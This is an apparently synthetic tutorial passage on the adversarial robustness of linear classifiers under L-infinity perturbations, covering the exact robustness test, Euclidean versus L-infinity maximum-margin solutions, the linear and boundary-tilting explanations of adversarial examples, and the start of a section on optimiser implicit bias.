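# Max-margin linear classifiers under L-infinity perturbations, and what projection steps change

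## Linear classifiers, L-infinity balls and the exact test for robustness

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight, adding the results and checking which side of a threshold the total falls on. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both work this way. Adversarial robustness is the study of how classifiers behave when somebody deliberately alters an input to get a wrong answer. The field grew quickly after Szegedy and colleagues found that well-trained image classifiers changed their answers in response to pixel changes that people could hardly see. Deciding whether a harmful change of a given size exists is hard for a neural network, but for a linear classifier it takes only a one-line formula. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) treats the linear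 case as a step towards guarantees for non-linear models.

### Inputs, scores and norms

An input is a vector x of d numbers, x₁ to x_d. For a greyscale image each number is the brightness of one pixel, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The classifier consists of a weight vector w, also of length d, and a single number b, the bias. It computes the score

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and outputs the sign of that score, +1 or −1. The inputs with score zero form a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), which separates the two classes.

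The correct label y is also +1 or −1. The signed score, y(w·x + b), is positive exactly when the classifier is right. Its size alone means little, because doubling w and b doubles every score without changing any decision. A sensible measure of robustness therefore divides the signed score by the size of w, and how to measure that size depends on which perturbations the adversary may make.

This section uses three norms to measure a vector. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The L2 norm, ‖v‖₂, is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The L-infinity norm, ‖v‖∞, is the largest absolute value of any entry. These norms can differ greatly in high dimensions. A vector with one entry of 1 and 99 entries of 0.1 has L-infinity norm 1, L2 norm about 1.41 and L1 norm 10.9. The 99 small entries have no effect on the L-infinity norm but contribute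 9.9 to the L1 norm.

An L-infinity adversary may replace x by x + δ for any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The budget ε (epsilon) is the most that any single coordinate may change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, suggest picturing a maximum allowance for each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels use it. The inputs the adversary can reach form the L-infinity ball around x, which is a cube with side 2ε. In two dimensions it is a square, whereas the L2 norm gives a circle and the L1 norm a diamond (Li, Xie and Li, 2020, in *SoK*, a survey of provable robustness).

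The cube extends farther from x in high dimensions than a two-dimensional picture suggests. In 100 dimensions, the center of each face is at Euclidean distance ε from x, but each of the 2¹⁰⁰ corners is at distance 10ε. The most damaging perturbation against a linear classifier is always at one of these corners.

### Why images, and why this budget

The budget comes from the precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel. This allows 256 levels of brightness, so the file cannot record differences much finer than 1/255 of the full range. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) starts from this fact. If every pixel moves by less than this precision, neither the camera nor the file could have recorded the change, so there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to it. Limiting the change in every pixel to a fixed amount gives an L-infinity bound.

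*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopted the L-infinity ball as a natural notion of similarity between images and left richer notions of perceptual similarity to future research. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses a radius of ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and ε = 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes the CIFAR-10 value as the most common setting.

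The original argument does not justify budgets this large, because a shift of eight brightness levels survives storage. The standard figures rest on a weaker premise, stated by Croce and colleagues, that the thresholds are small enough that the true label should stay the same. That seems about right for 8/255, though "invisible" would be too strong. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that images attacked at this budget scored 0.067 on average on LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual distance, against 0.074 for a harmless two-pixel crop and resize and 0.006 for a nearly lossless JPEG copy. On a minority of images, a person who looked closely could see the change.

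The budget is a modelling choice, and researchers have criticised it. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) goes further and argues that most papers on defences study toy games with no connection to a specific security concern. Its example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade a copyright filter. Viewers don't mind if that person crops the video or re-films it from a television screen, so a limit of a few brightness levels per pixel doesn't describe the changes the attacker can make.

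*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) finds that ImageNet models built to withstand perturbations of 4/255 can still have category boundaries that differ substantially from those of people. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. The perturbation budget does have the advantage of being explicit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, defends the L-infinity and L2 norms because each gives a definition precise enough for theorems, although neither models perception well. However, any guarantee covers only the stated norm and ε.

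### The exact test

Suppose the adversary knows w and b and wants to push the signed score of a correctly classified input down to zero. After a perturbation δ the signed score is

y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) + y(w·δ).

The adversary cannot change y(w·x + b), which depends only on the original input. The other term is a sum over coordinates, y w₁δ₁ + … + y w_d δ_d. An L-infinity budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the adversary can minimize each summand independently. With |δᵢ| ≤ ε, the lowest value of y wᵢδᵢ is −ε|wᵢ|, attained at δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). This moves every coordinate by the full budget, against the sign of its weight if the input is in the positive class and with the sign if it is in the negative class.

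Adding up the summands gives a total fall of ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which is ε‖w‖₁. The lowest signed score anywhere in the cube is therefore y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁, and the input is safe exactly when

y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖₁.

The inequality is both sufficient and necessary for robustness. If it holds, no perturbation within the budget can succeed, because none can lower the score by more than ε‖w‖₁. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) proves this for a linear classifier applied after a linear projection, which covers the plain classifier when the projection is the identity. If the inequality fails, the perturbation constructed in the derivation is a successful attack. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) use the same perturbation in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, to show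 that a shift of ε‖w‖₁ is attainable. A score of exactly zero counts here as a success for the adversary.

Solving for ε gives the robust radius, the smallest perturbation size at which the label of a correctly classified input can change:

robust radius = y(w·x + b) / ‖w‖₁.

Doubling w and b leaves this ratio alone, as it should. The ratio is also the L-infinity distance from x to the hyperplane.

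If the d weights have average magnitude m, then ‖w‖₁ = md, so a perturbation of size ε can move the score by up to εmd, which grows with the dimension. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* concludes that many tiny changes, each harmless alone, can add up to a large change in the output when the input has enough coordinates, even in a linear model. The paper supports this with an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It attacks a shallow softmax classifier, the multi-class version of logistic regression, with perturbations that let each pixel vary within a range of width 0.5. The classifier's error rate reached 99.9%, with average confidence of 79.3%. People can still read digits altered this much, because each MNIST pixel is roughly either ink or no ink.

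High accuracy does not guarantee robustness. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) show this with a simple example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. Their images have d pixels and show a single line, vertical in the positive class and horizontal in the negative class. They add a small amount t to every pixel of the positive images and subtract t from every pixel of the negative images. A linear classifier with all weights equal to 1/√d and bias −1 classifies all these images correctly, because it adds up the brightness and ignores the line's direction. Its signed score is t√d for every image. The L1 norm of its weights is d/√d = √d, so the exact test gives a robust radius of t. An adversary who shifts all pixels by t can erase the brightness difference while leaving the line, the only thing a person would look at, visible. When t is close to zero, the classifier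 still makes no errors on clean images, but a tiny perturbation is enough to fool it.

Pixel values in real images must lie between 0 and 1, so an adversary cannot darken a black pixel. The test above ignores these limits. It remains a valid guarantee, but it can reject a safe input. Replacing ε in each summand with the largest change the adversary can make to that pixel in the harmful direction makes the test exact again. For a positive-class image and a positive weight, that change is the smaller of ε and xᵢ.

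### A two-point example in 100 dimensions

A data set with two points in 100 dimensions illustrates the formula. The positive class contains only the point a, whose first coordinate is 1 and whose other 99 coordinates are 0.1. The negative class contains only −a. The first coordinate separates the classes strongly, while each of the other 99 separates them weakly, and a classifier may rely on any mixture of them. We use b = 0 throughout, so every figure for a also holds for −a.

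With w = a, the classifier weights each coordinate in proportion to its strength. The score of a is 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99, and the L1 norm of the weights is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the robust radius is 1.99/10.9, or about 0.183.

Now take w = (1, 0, …, 0), which reads the first coordinate and ignores the rest. The score of a drops to 1, but the L1 norm drops to 1 as well, and the robust radius is 1. The classifier that throws away 99 informative coordinates tolerates a budget more than five times as large. (The vector w = a is the Euclidean maximum-margin solution for these two points, and w = (1, 0, …, 0) the L-infinity one.)

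Suppose ε = 0.2, slightly more than the robust radius for w = a. The worst perturbation subtracts 0.2 from every coordinate of a, which leaves the first at 0.8 and the other 99 at −0.1. The first coordinate still contributes 0.8 toward the positive class, but the others contribute −0.99 in total, so the new score is 0.8 − 0.99 = −0.19 and the classifier gets the point wrong.

The score fell by 0.2 × 10.9 = 2.18, of which the strong coordinate accounts for 0.2 and the weak ones together for 1.98. The weak coordinates therefore account for over nine tenths of the fall, although they supplied only about half of the clean score, 0.99 out of 1.99. This is because a coordinate adds its weight times its value to the clean score, but the adversary can use it to lower the score by its weight times the budget, and the budget is the same for every coordinate however small its value. With w = (1, 0,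 …, 0), changes to the 99 weak coordinates have no effect, and the same adversary can only lower the score from 1 to 0.8.

### Other norms and several classes

Only the step that found the largest possible fall in the score is specific to the cube. For any norm, Faghri and colleagues define the dual norm of w, written D(w) here, as the largest value of |w·δ| over all δ of size at most one. The most an adversary with budget ε in the original norm can lower the score is εD(w), so the input is safe exactly when y(w·x + b) > εD(w), and the robust radius is y(w·x + b)/D(w).

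The dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The relevant norm of w against an L-infinity adversary is therefore the L1 norm. An L1 adversary has a fixed total perturbation to divide among the coordinates and does best to put all of it on the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, so the relevant norm is ‖w‖∞. The L2 norm is its own dual, which gives the Euclidean distance to a hyperplane.

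The direction of the best attack depends on the norm. A lemma of Melachrinoudis, which *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reproduces, gives the nearest point on the hyperplane for every p ≥ 1. Under L2, this point is the foot of the perpendicular, so coordinates move in proportion to their weights, while under L-infinity every coordinate with a non-zero weight moves by the same amount.

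With more than two classes, a linear classifier keeps a weight vector w_k and a bias b_k for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score. Let c be the correct class, and suppose the classifier predicts it. The adversary wins by lifting any one rival k above c, and what counts in that contest is the difference between the two scores. That difference is itself a linear score, with weights w_c − w_k, so the two-class test applies to it unchanged. The input is safe exactly when

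(w_c − w_k)·x + (b_c − b_k) > ε‖w_c − w_k‖₁ for every rival k.

Steunou and colleagues also give this condition. The robust radius is the smallest ratio, over all rivals k, of the score difference to ‖w_c − w_k‖₁. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the inputs that receive label c as a region with flat faces, one for each bordering rival, and the radius as the distance from x to the nearest face.

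The nearest face need not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose the runner-up scores 1 below c and its weights differ from those of c by 5 in L1 norm, while another class scores 2 below c and its weights differ by 20. Reaching the runner-up's face takes an L-infinity perturbation of 0.2, but reaching the other class's face takes only 0.1.

Bounding the two scores separately, by letting c fall by ε‖w_c‖₁ while k rises by ε‖w_k‖₁, is safe but too pessimistic. The same perturbation changes both scores, and where the two classes share a weight, the changes cancel in the difference between the scores. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* makes the same objection to penalising the weights in softmax regression, since the penalty treats each output as if the adversary could perturb it independently.

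### Proof and attack

No such formula is available for most models, so researchers bound the robust radius from above or below. This produces several quantities with similar names.

The robust radius is a property of a classifier and an input, whether or not anyone can compute it. A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the robust radius. *MACER* (2020), which builds its training method around the certified radius, writes the relation as 0 ≤ certified radius ≤ robust radius. Certified accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) defines this formally for classifiers that output a radius along with each label.

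A certified radius computed from Euclidean distance alone can be valid but much smaller than the robust radius. In the two-point example, the cube with budget ε fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 10ε, so a tenth of the Euclidean distance to the hyperplane is a valid certified radius. For w = a, the Euclidean distance is 1.41 and the certified radius is 0.141, not far below the robust radius of 0.183. For w = (1, 0, …, 0), the distance is 1 and the certified radius is 0.1, although the robust radius is 1. Ranking the two classifiers by certified radius therefore puts w = a first, even though w = (1, 0, …, 0) is more robust.

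An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that no perturbation within the budget can defeat. A tester searches the cube for a perturbation that changes the label and reports the accuracy that remains. Finding such a perturbation proves that the input isn't robust, but a failed search doesn't rule out perturbations that the tester didn't try, so the true robust accuracy may be lower. Croce and colleagues state that their leaderboard reports such upper bounds. They chose them because certificates often understate robustness by a wide margin and exact computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

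How loose the upper bound is depends on the attack. With w = a and ε = 0.2, both points are vulnerable, so the true robust accuracy is zero. Suppose a tester tries random corners of the cube, adding or subtracting 0.2 in each coordinate with equal probability. The score then changes with a standard deviation of about 0.28, but the tester needs it to fall by 1.99, about seven standard deviations. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, a random corner succeeds less than once in ten billion tries. A million failures would look like strong evidence of robustness, yet the corner given by the signs of the weights succeeds. Fawzi and colleagues proved a general version of this gap for linear classifiers under the Euclidean norm, where robustness to random noise exceeds worst-case robustness by a factor that grows like √d.

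Better attacks than coin tosses have also made networks look more robust than they were. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes robustness as a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) therefore reports one bound from attacks and another from certificates, and the true figure lies between them.

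For a linear classifier, there is no gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The formula for the radius is sound, meaning that no perturbation below the radius succeeds, and complete, meaning that some perturbation at the radius does. In the two-point example, certified accuracy for w = a is 100% at ε = 0.18 and zero at ε = 0.19, and the attack by signs gives the same two figures. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) cautions that the proof assumes real numbers, whereas computers round, so the radius a program computes may slightly exceed the true one, and adversarial examples can exist between the two. The 0.183 above is also rounded up, since 1.99/10.9 is 0.18257. It is fine as a description, but a certificate would have to round down to 0.182.

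## Euclidean maximum margin and L-infinity maximum margin

The exact test measures how robust a given linear classifier is, but it does not determine which classifier to choose. If one hyperplane separates a training set, infinitely many others usually do too. The classical hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) picks the separating hyperplane that maximizes the Euclidean distance to the nearest training point. Robustness to L-infinity perturbations depends on L-infinity distance instead, and a hyperplane that is best under one distance can be poor under the other.

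### Two optimisation problems

Suppose that some hyperplane separates the two classes. The Euclidean max-margin classifier solves

minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training point x with label y.

The L-infinity max-margin classifier solves the same problem with a different norm:

minimise ‖w‖₁ subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training point x with label y.

Both problems represent distance only implicitly, through the scale of the weights. A point with a signed score of 1 is farther from the hyperplane when the weights are smaller.

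To prove that the second problem gives the most robust linear classifier, we define the training radius as the smallest robust radius over the training points. By the exact test, this is the smallest signed score divided by ‖w‖₁. If we divide the w and b of any classifier that separates the data by its smallest signed score, its decisions and training radius stay the same, but its smallest signed score becomes 1. The rescaled classifier therefore satisfies the constraints and has training radius 1/‖w‖₁.

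Let w* solve the second problem. No classifier that satisfies the constraints has a smaller L1 norm, so no separating classifier has a training radius above 1/‖w*‖₁. The classifier w* attains this radius because all its signed scores are at least 1.

Only the formula for the radius in the proof depends on the L1 norm. Faghri and colleagues state the result for any norm, minimising the dual norm of w, and credit it to a textbook on robust optimization by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. The ordinary SVM is therefore the most robust linear classifier against a Euclidean adversary.

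The Euclidean problem is a quadratic program with a unique solution w, while the L-infinity problem becomes a linear program once each weight is split into a positive and a negative part. The linear program always has a solution with no more non-zero weights than training points, but it can have many solutions. For example, if the training set is (1, 1) in the positive class and (−1, −1) in the negative class, every pair of non-negative weights that add up to 1 gives the maximum training radius of 1. The Euclidean solution, (½, ½), is one of these pairs, so the same classifier can maximize both margins.

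### Cubes and convex hulls

A geometric argument gives the largest training radius without solving for w. Perturbations of size up to ε can move a training point anywhere in a cube of radius ε centered on it. A linear classifier withstands all such perturbations exactly when its hyperplane separates the positive cubes from the negative cubes.

The convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its points. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Thickening the hull by ε means adding every point within L-infinity distance ε of it. The thickened hull is exactly the set of all weighted averages of points in the class's cubes.

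If a hyperplane separates the cubes, it also separates the thickened hulls, because each side of a hyperplane contains every average of its points. The thickened hulls are therefore disjoint. Conversely, if the thickened hulls are disjoint, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a hyperplane strictly between them, which also separates the cubes.

The thickened hulls intersect exactly when some point p in one original hull is within 2ε of some point q in the other. If p and q are that close, their midpoint is within ε of both. Conversely, if some point is within ε of both p and q, then p and q are within 2ε of each other by the triangle inequality. The best training radius for a linear classifier is therefore half the L-infinity distance between the original hulls.

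The Euclidean version of this argument is a standard way to picture SVMs. *A Geometric Interpretation of v-SVM Classifiers* describes the optimal hyperplane as bisecting the shortest vector between the two hulls. *Duality and Geometry in SVM Classifiers* (Bennett and Bredensteiner, 2000) points out that changing the norm extends the argument to the SVM that minimises the L1 norm. The L-infinity hyperplane still passes through the midpoint of a closest pair of points, but unlike the Euclidean hyperplane, it need not be perpendicular to the line between them.

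The radius a linear classifier can achieve depends on the distance between the classes' convex hulls, which can be smaller than the distance between their points. For example, let the positive class be (2, 0) and (0, 2), and let the negative class be the origin. Each positive point is at L-infinity distance 2 from the origin, so the distances between points would allow a radius of 1. However, the hull of the positive class includes (1, 1), which is at distance 1 from the origin, so no straight line can achieve a radius above 0.5. The constraints force both weights to be at least 1, and w = (1, 1) with b = −1 achieves a radius of 0.5. The L-infinity solution uses both coordinates because neither one separates the classes alone. A nonlinear boundary can do better, since the square of radius 1 around the origin classifies every point correctly under any perturbation smaller than 1.

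### What the two solutions trade

In the two-point example, each class is a single point, so the convex hulls are the points a and −a. Their Euclidean distance is 2.82 and their L-infinity distance is 2, so the best possible margins are half these distances, 1.41 and 1. The Euclidean solution w = a attains the best Euclidean margin and the L-infinity solution w = (1, 0, …, 0) attains the best L-infinity margin, but neither attains the best margin under the other norm.

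Classifiers between these two show how much one margin falls as the other rises. They assign a weight of 1 to the strong coordinate and the same weight s to each of the 99 weak coordinates. The table gives their margins, including the margin against an L1 adversary, which is the score divided by the largest absolute weight.

| Weight s on each weak coordinate | L1 margin | Euclidean margin | L-infinity margin |
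|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.99 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 1.09 | 0.11 |

A weight of only 0.01 on each weak coordinate raises the Euclidean margin by 9% and nearly halves the L-infinity margin. Each of these weights only slightly increases how far an L-infinity adversary can lower the classifier's score, but the increases add up over 99 coordinates. The Euclidean, L-infinity and L1 margins are each largest for a different classifier. The L1 margin is largest when the classifier relies on every coordinate equally.

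The L-infinity solution loses the benefit of averaging noise across coordinates. If independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 is added to each coordinate, the noise in the score has standard deviation 0.5‖w‖₂, so the error rate depends only on the Euclidean margin. The classifier w = a errs on about 0.24% of noisy copies of a, because errors in different coordinates partly cancel. The classifier w = (1, 0, …, 0) errs on about 2.3%. It also uses only one measurement, so it cannot classify reliably if that sensor fails.

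The solution w = a is therefore better under independent noise, while w = (1, 0, …, 0) is better against an adversary who can shift all coordinates at once in the worst direction.

### The factor of √d

For any weight vector in d dimensions,

‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂.

We call the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ the spread of the weights. The L-infinity distance from a point to the hyperplane is the Euclidean distance divided by the spread. The spread is 1 if all the weight is on one coordinate, and the two distances are then equal. It is √d if all the weights have the same size, which is 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Weights drawn independently from a zero-mean Gaussian have a spread of about 0.8√d, or 22 for MNIST, so the spread of an ordinary dense weight vector is fairly close to the maximum.

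The Euclidean solution's L-infinity margin is smaller than the best possible by a factor of at most √d. Its L-infinity margin is at least 1/√d of the best Euclidean margin, and the best L-infinity margin cannot exceed the best Euclidean margin because a weight vector's L1 norm is never smaller than its L2 norm.

Two points are enough to reach about half of this factor. Suppose the weak coordinates of a have the value t instead of 0.1. The Euclidean solution then has radius

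(1 + (d − 1)t²) / (1 + (d − 1)t),

while the L-infinity solution still has radius 1. The first radius is smallest at t = 1/(√d + 1), where it equals 2/(√d + 1). In 100 dimensions this means a loss by a factor of 5.5 at t = 1/11. The running example, with t = 0.1, loses a factor of 5.48, so it is close to the worst case for a pair of points. In 784 dimensions the worst factor for a pair is 14.5.

Faghri and colleagues measured the same effect on synthetic, linearly separable data with more dimensions than training points. They trained linear classifiers suited to L-infinity, Euclidean and L1 adversaries and compared the largest perturbation each could withstand. For every adversary, the gap between the matching classifier and the others grew as the ratio of dimensions to training points increased.

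### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, and that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause the problem. Researchers had initially suspected that deep networks were too non-linear, with small pockets of wrong answers scattered through the input space.

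An adversary's effect on a linear score, ε‖w‖₁, grows with the number of inputs. The paper extends this argument to networks. Many common components, such as rectified linear units, are linear over large parts of their range because that makes them easier to train. Engineers also tune networks with S-shaped units to stay mostly in the nearly linear middle of the curve.

The best attack on a linear model should also work against a network that is nearly linear around the input. The paper's fast gradient sign method computes how the training loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For logistic regression, this gives the exact worst case. A logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under this attack at ε = 0.25. At the same ε, a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several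 linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of attacked MNIST digits with 97.6% average confidence. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, the paper shows an image whose predicted label changed at ε = 0.007.

These results are good evidence that a linear approximation is accurate enough to find attacks, but weaker evidence that linearity causes the vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out a gap in the argument about dimension. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the dimension d grows, the clean score w·x also grows in proportion to d, so the ratio of the adversary's change to the clean score stays constant.

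A linear SVM trained to distinguish MNIST 3s from 7s had 2.7% error both at 28 × 28 pixels and after the images were enlarged to 200 × 200, which multiplies the dimension by 51. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took a Euclidean perturbation of about 4.6 at the smaller size and 31 at the larger. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of pixels, gives root-mean-square changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, so the larger images were hardly easier to attack.

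The exact test shows when the dimension matters. With b = 0, the robust radius is a weighted average over the coordinates:

robust radius = Σ |wᵢ| · (y · sign(wᵢ) · xᵢ) / Σ |wᵢ|.

The quantity in brackets is the evidence that coordinate i gives for the correct label, and the average weights it by that coordinate's share of the total absolute weight. Copying every pixel 51 times leaves the average unchanged. Adding coordinates with weaker evidence lowers the average if the classifier gives them weight. If the two-point example grows from 99 to 783 weak coordinates, the radius of w = a falls from 0.183 to 0.111, and it cannot fall below 0.1. But the Euclidean margin rises from 1.41 to 2.97, so a defender who measured only that margin would see an improvement.

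Tanay and Griffin also construct a high-dimensional linear problem with no adversarial examples in the usual sense. Their images have 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, while the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images per class learns to ignore the left half and weight all pixels in the right half equally. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also place the resulting image between the classes.

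In the idealised version, the weights are exactly 0 or 1 and the boundary is halfway between black and white. A white image scores 2,500 and the L1 norm of the weights is 5,000, so the robust radius is 0.5. No classifier can do better, since the classes are only 1 apart. The spread of the weights is √5000, or about 71, which makes the L-infinity margin much smaller than the Euclidean margin. The L-infinity margin need not be small, though, if the Euclidean margin is large enough, and here the Euclidean margin is about 35.

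The objection shows that linearity and high dimension are not sufficient to make a classifier fragile. It does not refute the narrower claim that a linear classifier is fragile when it spreads its weight over many coordinates that each provide weak evidence compared with the perturbation budget. Faghri and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, writing that linear models "are not inherently weak" and can be robust to an extent that depends on the data set.

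The linear explanation of adversarial examples faces a separate difficulty in deep networks. In its strict form, the explanation implies that an input and its adversarial example share one linear region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines networks along straight lines through the input space, where a network built from piecewise linear units breaks up into linear segments. It finds that the input and its adversarial example lie in different regions, and that there is more non-linearity in the direction of the gradient sign attack than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result rules out the strict form but not a looser one, because a function can pass through many linear pieces and still fall fairly steadily, which is enough for the attack to work.

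### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin offer another explanation. Real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and they vary much more in some directions than in others. A boundary can separate the images correctly while lying at a shallow angle to the region they occupy. The boundary then runs close to the images, so a small step out of that region crosses it.

The reference point is the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer. Its weight vector points from one class mean to the other. The deviation angle δ of another linear classifier is the angle between that classifier's weight vector and the line through the two means.

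They derive the angle δ from a measure of how strong a classifier's adversarial examples are. They reflect the mean of one class through the boundary. The reflection lands on the other class's mean for the nearest-centroid classifier, and stays close to the original mean when the boundary almost touches that mean. The strength is the arctangent of the reflection's distance to the other class's mean divided by its distance to the original mean. When the boundary passes midway between the means, this strength equals δ.

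Accuracy on ordinary data may hardly change as δ grows, so it is a poor test for a tilted boundary. If the data don't vary at all in some direction, tilting the boundary along that direction changes no decisions. Tanay and Griffin calculate that for data from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the labels.

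They then replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise. A soft-margin SVM, which tolerates some training errors, stayed within 3° of the nearest-centroid direction. The hard-margin SVM separated every training image, including the noise, and had a deviation angle of 87°. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those for GoogLeNet.

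The hard-margin SVM is the Euclidean max-margin classifier, so in this experiment the classifier with the largest possible margin was severely fragile on typical images. The margin is the distance to the nearest training point, and a few corrupted points can make the two classes' convex hulls almost touch. Maximising the smallest distance then comes at the expense of the average distance. The L-infinity solution has the same weakness, because its margin cannot exceed the best Euclidean margin. The usual remedy is to relax the requirement to separate every point. Bennett and Bredensteiner show that the soft-margin SVM corresponds to shrinking each hull away from its outliers before finding the closest points.

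On MNIST 3s and 7s, the deviation angle rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation (the heaviest penalty on large weights) to 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With weaker regularisation than that, the SVM fitted the training set almost perfectly by tilting along directions in which the images vary little, and it became less accurate and more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

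### How the two explanations fit together

Let D be half the Euclidean distance between the class means, and suppose the boundary passes midway between them. Each mean is then at Euclidean distance D cos δ from the boundary. Dividing by the spread gives the L-infinity distance:

L-infinity distance from a class mean to the boundary = D · cos δ · ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁.

Boundary tilting reduces cos δ, and spreading the weights over many coordinates reduces ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁. Either effect alone can make a classifier fragile.

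In the two-point example, D is 1.41 and w = a is the nearest-centroid classifier. Its deviation angle is zero, and reflection across the boundary maps each class exactly onto the other. It has no adversarial examples by Tanay and Griffin's condition, yet an L-infinity budget of 0.2 defeats it. The whole loss comes from its spread of 7.7. The solution w = (1, 0, …, 0) has a deviation angle of 45°, which lowers the Euclidean distance by 29%, but its spread is only 1. This second classifier is more robust to L-infinity perturbations, even though its deviation angle is worse.

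This example shows that the choice of norm can reverse a ranking. Tanay and Griffin call that choice a technical point of little practical importance, except for deciding which direction to move in. Their measure suits a Euclidean adversary, but even then it describes the class means rather than the most vulnerable points.

Their corrupted images show the opposite case. The class means differ by 0.95 in each of the 5,000 pixels on the right, so D is about 34. For the soft-margin SVM, with a spread near 71 and almost no tilt, the formula gives an L-infinity distance of about 0.47. For the hard-margin SVM, the tilt alone reduces the Euclidean distance to about 1.6. If its noise-like weights have the spread of Gaussian weights in 10,000 dimensions, about 80, the L-infinity distance is roughly 0.02, or 5/255. On this estimate, the spread barely changes between the two classifiers, so nearly all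 of the drop comes from the tilt.

The two sides also disagree about what attacks on linear models look like. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* finds that the attack on 3s and 7s bears no recognisable relation to the digits. Tanay and Griffin think the relation is recognisable, because the weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7. Part of this disagreement comes from the norm, because the L-infinity attack changes an almost irrelevant pixel as much as an important one, while the Euclidean attack keeps more of the digits' shape. Tanay and Griffin's stronger point is that the perturbations are plainly visible for MNIST but not for GoogLeNet, a difference that linearity alone does not explain.

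They hypothesise that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of boundary tilting caused by overfitting, but their experiments with linear classifiers cannot confirm this. The experiments do show that ordinary regularisation may fail to prevent tilting when a classifier works on transformed features. When they rescaled each MNIST pixel to have the same variance before training a soft-margin SVM, test error fell to 1.2%, but the deviation angle rose to 95% of a right angle. A few pixels near the edge of the image dominated the resulting weights. Concentrated weights keep the spread low, but these pixels hardly vary between images and carry little evidence, so an attacker could change the predicted class without altering the digit.

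## Which margin training finds, and how it carries over to new data

Most linear classifiers are trained by setting all weights to zero and running an optimiser that adjusts them step by step to reduce a chosen loss function, rather than by solving either of the two margin problems. Although this procedure does not explicitly maximise a margin, on separable data the weights still approach a maximum-margin classifier. Which margin they maximise depends on the optimiser, and researchers call this preference the optimiser's implicit bias.

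### How the optimiser chooses a direction

The exponential loss of a training point is exp(−y w·x), with b = 0 here and in the rest of the section. If w separates the training set, doubling w doubles every signed score and lowers the loss, so no finite w minimizes the loss. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow along any separating direction, including directions with tiny margins. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)), is almost equal to the exponential loss once the signed scores are large.

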